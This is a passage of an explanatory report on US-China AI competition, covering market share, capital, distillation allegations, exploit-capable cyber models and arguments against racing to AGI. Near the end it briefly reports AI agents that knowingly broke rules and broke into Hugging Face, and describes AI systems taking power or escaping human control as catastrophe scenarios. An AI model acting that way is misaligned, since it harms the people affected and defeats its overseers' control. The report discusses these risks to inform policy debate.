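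Wang and Siler-Evans concluded that American dominance was likely due to "a first-mover advantage and superior model capabilities". They reached this conclusion by ruling out other explanations, which doesn't separate the effects of the two that remain. The DeepSeek episode suggests that quality mattered more. If habit were what kept people with ChatGPT, a good rival should have gained users slowly, but DeepSeek's R1 helped to quadruple the Chinese share in two months. Wang and Siler-Evans think switching costs are low, since a user has no files to convert and almost nothing to relearn, and they call the American position "fragile".

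The later fall in the Chinese share is harder to interpret. Visits to American services kept rising during the surge, so many people were probably trying DeepSeek while still using ChatGPT, and some may have gone back to the service they already knew. But American models were also improving. For example, OpenAI added an image generator to ChatGPT in March 2025, and ChatGPT's traffic rose considerably.

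Website visits leave out phone apps, models that people download and run themselves, and the interfaces through which businesses connect their software to a model. Those businesses should find switching hardest, and the interfaces brought in about 85% of Anthropic's revenue. Leaving out downloads probably understates the Chinese share. The figures also end in August 2025, before much of the recent growth in Chinese models.

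More recently, Chinese models have gained share among American companies whose software makes switching easy, but most companies haven't set up their software that way. Human Progress' *Chinese AI Models Are Gaining Ground with US Companies* quotes a CNBC report that Chinese models' share of American companies' tokens on OpenRouter, a platform that makes it easy to switch models, rose from 4.5% in the first half of 2025 to more than 30% in every week since 8 February 2026. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, based on business spending, finds that few American companies use Chinese models at all. Only 5.8% of the AI-buying companies in Ramp's data used a platform like OpenRouter in June 2026. Ramp expects OpenAI and Anthropic to keep many of the others through better distribution and greater trust.

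Ordinary companies will therefore probably stay with the American leaders, out of habit and trust, for longer than software developers will, since developers can compare models every week.

### Capital, talent and standards

Investors have put large sums into the leading American developers. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, and Global Neighbours' *China's Tech Sector Catches AI Funding Fever* explains that investors are betting on a few winners. Revenue is also concentrated. OpenAI and Anthropic take about 89% of the sales in one database of AI start-ups, up 4.5 percentage points from six months earlier, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic, OpenAI Hold Majority Of Startup AI Revenue*. Private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, although the Chinese figure leaves out a lot of state money.

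Capital may have flowed to the United States for reasons other than its lead in AI. The country had the world's deepest capital markets long before ChatGPT, and Washington bars American venture capitalists from investing in some Chinese technologies. Investors also back followers they believe in. DeepSeek has raised more than $20 billion, and Rhodium found that its valuation was 163 times its recurring revenue, against 21 times for Anthropic. Chinese laboratories may find it hard to keep raising money at such high valuations, because the STAR 50, China's counterpart to the Nasdaq, fell 43% between late July and late November.

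Researchers have a reason to work where chips are available, but Yao left OpenAI for Tencent. Han Lin of the Asia Group, a consultancy, told the New York Times that China has exceptional engineers but lacks investors who can absorb failure. This is too little evidence to establish which way talent is flowing.

Standards may help the leader less than people expect, because a standard that anyone can adopt makes it easier for customers to leave the company that invented it. OpenAI's format for sending requests to a model became common, and DeepSeek accepts it too, so a developer can often switch from OpenAI to DeepSeek by changing a few lines of code.

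Wide use might also give a country influence over international rules and technical norms, as Wang and Siler-Evans suggest. That gain would go to whoever has the most users, so China could win it even if its models were behind. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) argues that Chinese open models are already gaining this influence. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes a similar advantage in data, because Chinese factories that use cheap open models produce records of real industrial work, which may improve later models in ways American companies can't easily copy. Both forecasts are plausible, and neither depends on building the best model first.

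### Withholding the best model: Claude Mythos Preview

A leader that sells its best model gives rivals a chance to study it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and chose not to sell it to the public. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from Anthropic, describes it as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits (working attacks that use flaws in software) from start to finish without human help. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to 12 partners, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, and about 40 other organisations, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar model. Exame's *Chinesa Z.ai diz que novo modelo supera Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic expected other companies to need six to twelve months to develop one.

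Beijing was alarmed and pressed Chinese companies to match Mythos, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint (2026). In June the Chinese security company 360 announced a system called Tulongfeng, which it said could find flaws as well as Mythos. Its chief executive, Zhou Hongyi, said that such a powerful weapon "can't remain solely in American hands", according to Mint's *Chinese startup claims it can match Mythos level performance*. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 the same month, and some testers thought it could match Mythos at finding bugs with extra prompting.

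Government tests suggested that these claims were premature. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested it and other models on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The strongest models gained full control, the most serious result, in an average of 20 cases, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

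Zhipu came much closer with GLM-5.3, which it announced on 14 August, about four months after Mythos Preview. How good the match was depends on the test and on which Mythos you compare it with:

- Anthropic's own test of building complete exploits gave GLM-5.3 50 successes in 410 attempts and Mythos Preview 56, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*.
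- Zhipu compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5, a later model. GLM-5.3 was slightly better at finding flaws, with 84.5% against 83.8%, but scored 54.4% against 78.0% at turning them into attacks, as CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports.
- Across a wider set of cyber tests, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put GLM-5.3 where the best closed models had stood six to seven months before.

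Zhipu thus nearly matched the April model on one important skill, sooner than Anthropic had expected, but by then Anthropic had a stronger model. Zhipu said it had used the same base model as for GLM-5.2 and trained it on longer and more varied tasks. It didn't need new pretraining, let alone a copy of Mythos. Anthropic's announcement may even have helped, because Chinese laboratories learned from it that such a capability was possible, and Yao had said that they work best on problems they know can be solved.

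The months of exclusive access were still valuable. Fasano and colleagues report that the Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Some of that benefit reached China too, since a repair to a widely used browser or operating system protects everyone who installs it. If the United States had instead used the model to attack foreign networks, it would have kept more of the gain, at least until others caught up.

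Withholding a model also means giving up the revenue that is supposed to keep the leader ahead. Anthropic partly avoided this by selling Claude Fable 5 with cybersecurity safeguards and keeping Mythos 5, the version without them, for vetted organisations. The Trump administration went further and tried to stop people outside the United States from using either model, but later revoked the order.

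### Decisive strategic advantage

In the most ambitious version of the argument, the first country to build advanced AI could dominate all its rivals and stop them from ever catching up, even if they could easily copy its models. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term for this dominance, "decisive strategic advantage", in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

The argument is that the same lag gives the leader a bigger advantage when AI improves faster. Suppose the capability of AI, on some suitable measure, doubles every *D* months, and the follower is *L* months behind. The leader's systems are then 2^(*L*/*D*) times as capable. With a lag of six months and a doubling time of a year, that is about 1.4 times. If the doubling time fell to one month, the same lag would make them 64 times as capable. A lag that hardly matters today could therefore give the leader an enormous advantage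 if AI began to speed up its own development. The leader would have to turn that advantage into power before the follower reached the same level, for example by disabling a rival's computer networks, designing weapons the rival couldn't counter, or sabotaging its AI programme. The leader's government would also have to be willing to do this.

Several influential Americans have held some form of this view. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological superiority over Iraq in 1991. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the United States and its allies might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, because AI can help build better AI. In September 2026 he wrote that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger" to the world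 and called for continued controls on chips. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and gains from those controls, though this doesn't make his argument wrong.

JPMorganChase finds similar thinking in the Biden administration, which assumed that AGI was possible and that the consequences would be irreversible if China built it first, so it concentrated on restricting Chinese access to technology. Xi Jinping has made the weaker claim that AI will determine whether China can compete globally. JPMorganChase thinks China is betting mainly on widespread use of AI, while the United States is betting on having the best models.

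Nobody has yet shown that an AI lead can produce this sort of dominance. Mythos is the closest thing to a test because it gave one country an ability with obvious military uses, but Chinese developers largely matched that ability within months. People who expect such dominance can reply that Mythos was far too weak to count and that the decisive systems will come later. They may be right, but only if progress becomes much faster than it was in 2026, and the revenue and market shares of today's chatbots are little evidence of whether it will. American policy is no longer based entirely on that expectation. According to JPMorganChase, the Trump administration has put more emphasis on selling American technology abroad and has moved towards a policy meant to work whether or not AGI arrives soon.

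## The case that a country can follow and lose little

People who think a country can come second and lose little accept a delay like Zhipu's, four months behind Mythos Preview, because the leader has already paid for the failed experiments. In their view, a follower that uses the results well gets most of the benefit at a fraction of the cost. This works only if knowledge spreads quickly from the leader and using AI matters more than inventing it.

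### How knowledge gets out

Much of the knowledge a follower needs is public, because AI laboratories have long published their methods and many Chinese ones still do. DeepSeek's R1, for example, helped popularise mixture of experts, a design that saves a lot of computing by using only a small part of the model for each token. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission reports that this design is now standard in leading models.

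Developers also build on each other's open weights. DeepSeek built smaller versions of R1 on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. DeepSeek says the 32-billion-parameter version can outperform o1-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI.

Researchers also take their knowledge with them when they move. Moonshot's Yang Zhilin wrote his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University under Ruslan Salakhutdinov, who has run AI research at Apple, and turned down a job at Apple to start a company (Liu, 2026, *What is China's Kimi K3 and why is the US so rattled*). People like Yang and Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI employee, know things that papers usually leave out, such as which promising ideas failed.

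Sometimes a follower only needs to know that something can be done, as Yao said of pretraining. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI didn't publish the training method and hid most of the model's reasoning from users, but its rivals now knew that reinforcement learning could produce such a model. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1 and explained how it had trained the model.

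It's hard to say how much DeepSeek saved. The famous figure of $5.6 million is for V3, the model underneath R1, and covers only the cost of renting chips for the final training run, not the earlier research or failed experiments. US security agencies have since called the figure misleading because it also omits the value of data that DeepSeek allegedly took from American models. Even a total several times larger would be well below the estimated cost of more than $100 million for GPT-4, an older and weaker model.

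### Distillation

Google researchers developed distillation in 2015 for image and speech systems, as Toner (2026) explained in testimony to the US Senate. In that version, a student model learns from the probabilities a teacher model produces. Shown a photograph of a husky, the teacher might put 80% on "husky", 19% on "wolf" and 1% on "cat". A student trained to match those numbers learns both the right label and that huskies look like wolves.

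A company outside OpenAI or Anthropic can't usually see such probabilities for their best models, so it collects written answers. Suppose a company wants to improve its own model at algebra. It writes 100,000 problems, sends them to a stronger model, and saves the worked solutions. It discards those with a wrong final answer and fine-tunes its model on the rest. At two cents per solution, the data costs $2,000. The company's model learns methods that the stronger model's developer may have needed months of trial and error to produce, but only for the kinds of problem the company included.

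Developers routinely distil their own large models into small, fast ones, and Toner says most people also accept distillation for academic use. The dispute is over companies using a rival's model to build a competing product, which the American developers' terms forbid. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fake accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude. In April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that such campaigns let foreign companies release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

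The US government made its most detailed accusation of distillation on 8 September 2026, in a joint advisory from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) covers the advisory in detail. The agencies alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. CyberScoop quotes them as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

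The agencies also alleged that the companies bought access through a grey market of resellers, known as "transfer stations", and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. They said DeepSeek asked models to write out their reasoning step by step, because a student model learns more from that than from an answer alone. MiniMax, they said, redirected its requests to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

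China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day that the accusation was baseless. It called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and said that American developers had themselves disclosed distilling Chinese models, according to National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026). Moonshot, which had denied a similar charge in July, declined to comment, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are 'groundless'*. The four companies that the Associated Press approached did not immediately respond. On 30 September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distilling models, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

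The agencies said that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of all this, but SecureWorld points out that they gave no direct evidence of state direction. The amount of data was also small. Alibaba trained Qwen3-Max on 36 trillion tokens, and a few billion tokens is about a hundredth of one percent of that. Distillation on this scale can't replace pretraining, but it can help a great deal in the later stages of training, where a small set of very good examples teaches a model to reason, write software or use tools. The agencies say the companies were after those skills.

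### Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the most disputed case. Moonshot announced the model on 16 July 2026 and published its weights eleven days later, with a 47-page technical report. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight language model. It scored 57 on an index of general ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis, against 60 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 59 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5*.

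Kratsios soon alleged that Moonshot had distilled Fable through an internal platform that switched between access methods to avoid detection. NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* reports that he also said Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips and had used more of them in Thailand. If so, Moonshot built K3 partly with American chips as well as American models.

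Huang Zhenxin, Moonshot's head of business, credited three of the company's own inventions, according to 聯合新聞網's *Kimi K3遭控蒸餾Claude*. One is a training method that lets a model learn as much from 20 trillion tokens as it otherwise would from 40 trillion, which sounds like the doubling that Yang described at the Beijing summit in January. Another lets the model keep track of very long texts with less computation. The third improves the flow of information between the model's layers, and Huang said it made the model 25% more efficient to run.

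In 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi"偷师"Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, Moonshot employee Randy Xia jokes that the company must have set a world record by distilling Fable and training K3 in 15 days, since Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. But Anthropic had first launched Fable 5 on 9 June, about five weeks before K3. Five weeks is still too short to train such a large model from scratch, though it may be long enough to add Fable's answers at the end of training. The agencies also allege that Moonshot had been distilling earlier Claude and GPT models since mid-2025.

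Some of the evidence comes from K3 itself. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, analysed K3's answers statistically and found that it identified itself as Claude in a significant share of them. A model can learn to do this from Claude's answers on the public internet, so the finding doesn't prove a secret campaign. K3 was also much weaker in mathematics and cybersecurity than its general scores suggested, which The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) treats as a possible sign of distillation.

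The two explanations are compatible. The Week's *Moonshot's Kimi K3, the Chinese AI model spooking Silicon Valley* quotes Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology at Stanford, as saying that China's advances "cannot be explained by distillation alone". Moonshot probably had good ideas and may well have had help from Claude too. Either way, a start-up with far less money than OpenAI came within a few points of the best public models. K3 wasn't especially cheap for customers, however. A typical task cost $0.94, about the same as on GPT-5.6 Sol and half as much as on Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

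### What it costs to arrive eight months later

A follower also benefits from falling prices. In September 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games falls by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). For example, in January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question.

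If the cost of an answer falls 13-fold in twelve months at a steady rate, a follower that reaches the same score eight months later pays 13^(−8/12), or about 18%, of what the first user paid.

The result depends a good deal on how fast prices fall. Roodman and Bye find that they fall fastest, 75-fold a year, just after a model first reaches a given score, perhaps because developers can charge a premium until rivals arrive. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites separate estimates for two mathematics tests, 24.5-fold on one and 3.23-fold on the other.

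| Fall in cost per year | Share of the original cost after eight months |
|--|--|
| 3.23-fold | 46% |
| 13-fold | 18% |
| 24.5-fold | 12% |
| 75-fold | 6% |

All these figures are for running a model. A country that wants its own model must also pay to train it, and Epoch's estimate doesn't include that. The leader's costs also fall. The economist Alex Tabarrok makes this point in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026) and concludes that open models threaten the leading companies less than people think. In Epoch's example, OpenAI sold both the expensive model and the cheap one that followed. Falling prices are therefore a better reason to wait before buying AI than to wait before building it.

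Open models make it hard for a leader to keep profiting from an old achievement. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that open models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip trailed the frontier by a year or less, so a company that wants to charge a premium has to keep building something better.

### The spread of Chinese open models

Chinese developers had released 32 open models by 2022 and 337 by 2025, according to USCC's analysis of Epoch's data. The American total was still larger, rising from 213 to 622, but Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face in August 2025. Late that year, seven of the ten most downloaded models were Chinese. Developers also published new versions of Chinese models at nearly twice the rate of American ones.

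Chinese open models have clearly spread widely among developers, but their use by businesses is harder to measure. Airbnb runs customer-service chatbots on Qwen because it is cheap and good enough. USCC also repeats a venture capitalist's rough estimate that 80% of American start-ups build on Chinese models. Ramp's spending data seems inconsistent with that estimate, since it shows few American companies using Chinese models. But a start-up that downloads free weights and runs them itself may make no payment for Ramp to count.

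### Wide use against invention

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who co-wrote the 2023 review of Chinese language models, draws on history to argue that the wide use of general-purpose technologies matters more than their invention. These technologies, such as electricity, keep improving, have uses in almost every industry, and lead to further inventions there.

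Ding argues that general-purpose technologies have their main effect decades after they are invented, once they have spread through the whole economy, and that the country that spreads them best gains the most. Many scholars have instead explained economic leadership by new industries, in which a country invents something important, dominates the industry while it grows fast, and collects the profits. In Ding's account, spreading a technology takes a large number of ordinary engineers who can adapt it to local needs, and this matters more than having a few brilliant inventors.

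In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in synthetic dyes and other chemicals. But the United States, not Germany, overtook Britain as the leading industrial economy, and Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through American factories. A century later Japan took the lead in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected it to become the dominant economy. It didn't, and Ding's explanation is that the United States used computers in far more industries.

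These cases are better evidence that wide use matters than that a country can follow and lose little. The United States invented much of the computer technology it spread, and in Ding's earliest case, the Industrial Revolution, Britain invented many of its own machines. Ding has also argued that China has a "diffusion deficit", meaning that it spreads new technology less well than its research would suggest. Each of these changes also took decades, so history may be a poor guide if AI improves much faster than factories can adapt to it.

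China's government is trying to speed up the spread of AI through AI Plus, the programme behind its targets for 2027 and 2030. Beijing subsidises the use of AI models, and several provinces have offered to cut data centres' electricity bills by up to half. This support hasn't always created demand, and data centres in those provinces were running at only 20% to 30% of capacity.

USCC explains how open models could help Chinese industry. A manufacturer can spot faulty parts without a frontier model. It can fine-tune a small open model in days on pictures from its own production line, then run it on modest hardware that export controls don't affect. Each day's work produces more pictures, which improve the next version. Nvidia researchers, in a paper USCC cites, estimate that small models cost 10 to 30 times less to run than frontier ones and can do most of the routine steps in automated work.

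One factory in Guangdong used AI and high-definition cameras to improve its inspections, cutting its equipment repair rate by 20% and saving over a million yuan (about $140,000) a year. That is useful, but China would need a very large number of such successes to affect its national income. Data is also a problem. Tang Jie wrote in the *People's Daily* in April 2025 that China's good data was "fragmented and scattered", and strict rules on personal data make it hard for companies to share what they have. The USCC's claim that these gains will compound is a forecast, but a reasonable one because each attempt costs little.

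### What could go wrong for a follower

The leader can try to stop others from copying its models. In their September advisory, the US agencies asked American developers to look for new accounts that reach maximum use immediately, and to share what they find with one another. They also recommended giving suspected distillers slightly worse answers without telling them, which would spoil the data. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already begun in April to exchange information about copying.

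Such measures will probably slow distillation without ending it. A legitimate business with heavy use can look much like a distiller, so a developer that is too suspicious will give worse answers to legitimate customers. A company that can switch to a new model within 24 hours can presumably switch accounts as well. Monitoring also can't stop rivals from using methods that are already published, or from acting on the knowledge that something is possible.

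US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has a different objection. "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us," he said on the day of the advisory, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). A model trained only to imitate another will indeed struggle to surpass it. But "never" is too strong, because a laboratory can use imitation to reach a good starting point and then train the model further with reinforcement learning. The objection also matters to people who are content to be second only where a few months' delay is dangerous, as it might be in cyberwar.

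Successful copying can also leave followers with less to copy. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, explains that developers spend billions on training and hope to earn it back from subscriptions and paid access. If cheap copies took those customers, the leaders would have less money to develop the next model. That hasn't happened so far; American developers' revenue grew very quickly in 2026.

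Loss of access is probably the most serious danger. Using AI widely requires chips as well as models. Moonshot suspended new subscriptions two days after launching K3 because it couldn't meet demand. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis that put 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity in the United States and 14% in China. A shortage of computing capacity affects AI agents that work for hours on a difficult task much more than small models on factory floors.

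### Countries further behind

Most countries can't hope to match either leader, and they have to decide how much of a model to build themselves. South Korea wants to build its own. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams to compete for state support, including chips and data, to develop a Korean foundation model. In January 2026 it dropped two of them. One was led by Naver, the country's largest internet company and one of its most experienced AI developers. The ministry was willing to lose Naver because its team had used a component from Alibaba's Qwen and so failed the ministry's test of independence.

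Singapore instead built on foreign open models. AI Singapore, a national programme, develops the SEA-LION models for the languages of Southeast Asia. Earlier versions used American open models, and in November 2025 the programme released one based on Qwen. Singapore avoided the cost of pretraining and could focus on languages such as Burmese and Malay, which large developers tend to neglect.

A country can also pay for an American service. This gives it the best models with the least work, but the US government can interrupt the supply, as it briefly tried to do with Anthropic's newest models. Nobody can switch off an open model that a country has already downloaded, but the next version may come with conditions. Under Moonshot's licence for K3, companies that sell access to AI models and earn more than $20 million a year must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before they use K3 commercially,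 according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*.

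## The case that no country gains from racing

Some researchers think nobody should race for the most powerful AI systems. They think a country that rushes to build AGI before its rivals will gain less power than it hopes, and that rushing makes disasters more likely, including some that would ruin the winner.

The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, give the fullest version of the argument. A country races, in their sense, if its decisions about advanced AI are driven mainly by the wish to reach AGI before others do. They ask only whether this serves the racing country's own interests. People who favour racing, they say, usually believe four things:

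- Developers can build AGI soon.
- A country that controls AGI while its rivals don't will gain a decisive strategic advantage.
- Every other country's security depends on who gets that advantage.
- Some other country is already racing or soon will be.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is very dangerous even if all four beliefs are true. They then dispute two of those beliefs, that AGI brings dominance and that rivals are bound to race.

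### Why winning would be dangerous

A racing country gives up some safety for speed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe five kinds of catastrophe that this tradeoff makes more likely, each of which could kill 100 million people or do comparable harm. AI systems with goals their designers never intended could take power from humans. A small group could use obedient systems to take over the world. One country could start a war to stop another from getting AGI. Rapid disruptions could accumulate until societies collapse. Under pressure from competitors, people could hand over one decision after another to AI until they no longer controlled their institutions.

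Those who favour racing often reply that researchers will solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their designers intend. But alignment would prevent only the first of these catastrophes. Preventing the others also requires laws, treaties and public debate, and racing countries have little of the time and openness that these need.

Racing also makes alignment harder to solve. If it doubles the speed of AI development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one arrives, so they know less about safety at every level of capability. Many safety methods also depend on someone being willing to stop. Finding out that a model is dangerous does little good if its developer won't delay it for fear of falling behind. Faster progress does give researchers better models to study and better AI assistants, but a developer in a race has strong reasons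 to use those assistants to build the next model rather than for safety research.

Racing could also make nuclear war more likely. AI might help a country find its rival's submarines and missile launchers. A government that feared losing its nuclear weapons in a surprise attack might be quicker to fire them, even if the fear was mistaken. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that this kind of danger follows from the racers' own beliefs. If superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and if governments care most about survival, then a government losing the race has strong reason to do something desperate.

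AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* compares racing to superintelligence with developing the atomic bomb, which gave the United States enormous influence at first. But an arms race followed, and President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even.

### Why the prize may be smaller than it looks

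Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead in AI would bring dominance. They imagine AI progress as a series of capability levels. To dominate a rival at level 15, a country might need to be at level 30, though racers seem to assume that at some point a lead of one level will be enough. A rival one level behind would have much the same weapons and research tools. Military strength also depends on large numbers of drones and other equipment, which factories take time to build however clever the designs are.

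So far, Chinese developers have usually stayed close behind the leaders. Zhipu, for example, nearly matched Mythos Preview on one important skill after four months. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, predicts that Chinese laboratories would also follow closely if American ones built superintelligence. Its author doubts that the United States could keep a monopoly on superintelligence any more than it could on the atomic bomb, unless the advantage were immediately decisive.

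A follower can also catch up without better research, by stealing a copy of the leader's model parameters. Security researchers rate AI companies on a five-level scale, and a company at the top level can withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put the companies at level two or three and doubted that they could reach level four or five within months. A thief would still need skilled engineers to improve the stolen model and enough chips to run it. For China, where chips are scarce, theft would therefore do more to close a gap in knowledge than a gap in computing power.

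A country that expects to be dominated might also attack its rival. It could plant faults in the rival's software, or use cyberattacks or missiles against the data centres where the rival trains its models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum believe that no developer can currently rule out such attacks, and that a successful one would stop work at a data centre almost immediately.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in 2025 to turn this threat into deterrence, called mutual assured AI malfunction. Each country would hold back from building superintelligence because it expected the others to sabotage the attempt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might buy time but could break down in several ways. Better algorithms and chips may eventually let developers do without huge data centres, which are the obvious targets. If companies learn to stop cyberattacks, governments will have only missiles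 left for sabotage. If rivals start to hide their work, a government might fire at the wrong data centre.

A fast enough intelligence explosion, in which AI systems keep improving their successors, could put the leading country many levels of capability ahead before rivals had time to steal its technology or attack it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept this but reply that a country gains dominance only if it still controls its AI, which becomes harder the faster the systems improve.

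### What the two countries would choose

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum sum up the choice by scoring each outcome. The scores show which outcomes a country should prefer, but not by how much.

| Outcome for one country | As racers see it | After the argument |
|--|--|--|
| Both countries hold back | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both countries race | 2 | 1 |
| Its rival races alone | 0 | 0 |

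In the racers' version of the game, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. The argument against racing changes the scores. The dangers of racing lower the score for a joint race, and doubts about dominance lower the score for racing alone. Cooperation raises the score for holding back together from 3 to 5, because the two countries can share safety research and agree on rules. With these new scores, each country does best by doing what the other does, which game theorists call a stag hunt or trust dilemma.

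The argument depends heavily on that last change. Without it, a country that expects its rival to hold back scores 3 whether it races or not, and a country that expects its rival to race should still race. Doubts about dominance alone therefore don't make restraint the better choice. Cooperation also has to bring benefits of its own, and each country has to trust the other enough to try it.

### Being overtaken, going to war and losing control

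Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) apply this reasoning to international relations in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They warn the United States that a race carries three risks: China could overtake it, the competition could lead to war, or humanity could lose control of AI. Countries faced the first two in earlier arms races, but the third is new. Two of the three researchers also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so this paper is more a development of that argument than independent confirmation of it.

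Each risk can make the others worse. A government that fears being overtaken may let AI make more military decisions, because AI reacts faster than people. That leaves less time to calm a crisis. A weaker country that is losing ground may be especially tempted to hand over these decisions. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system, designed to automate part of the decision to launch nuclear weapons, is a precedent. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so two governments could each believe they would win a war.

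Fear of being overtaken can also lead developers to skip safety work. If several developers are close to superintelligence, the least careful one may determine what happens to everyone. Rendall and colleagues note that current AI systems knowingly break rules to pursue their goals, and cite investigations of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. That incident shows that developers can temporarily lose control of agents, but it does not show that they would permanently lose control of a superintelligence.

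Rendall and colleagues are less sure that one country would attack another to stop its AI programme, because China and the United States both have nuclear weapons and most politicians still regard superintelligence as science fiction. The same disbelief also makes governments less careful about losing control of AI. If an intelligence explosion were visibly under way in one country, the other might take much greater risks. Taiwan adds to the danger because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China and the United States already disagree about its status.

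Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the danger of misaligned AI is a reason for the United States to build a large lead, because it could use part of that lead to work on alignment and then impose safe rules on everyone else. Rendall and colleagues reply that this would work only if China let the United States get that far without attacking, and if the US government actually used its lead for safety. They doubt the second condition because the Trump administration has shown little concern about alignment. An American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a would-be dictator inside the United States.

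### The argument in China

Yi Zeng, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has made a similar argument for years. He signed the open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, and MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes him telling the UN Security Council that people "haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind". 观察者网's *曾毅：AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026) reports that he said at the World Peace Forum in Beijing in July 2026 that nobody could ever build an AI system mathematically certain to be safe.

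Zeng connected this to the race in an interview with the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, which China Daily published in English as *Superintelligence development* (2026). He said a country might be able to build the first superintelligence alone, but making it safe for everyone would take global cooperation. He thought it better to slow down a little than to rush into something irreversible. In the Chinese text, 人民日报 (2026), he also called the harm of an AI arms race incalculable and said that developed countries with advanced technology had a special duty to prevent reckless development. The English version refers only to "countries with advanced AI technologies", which would include China.

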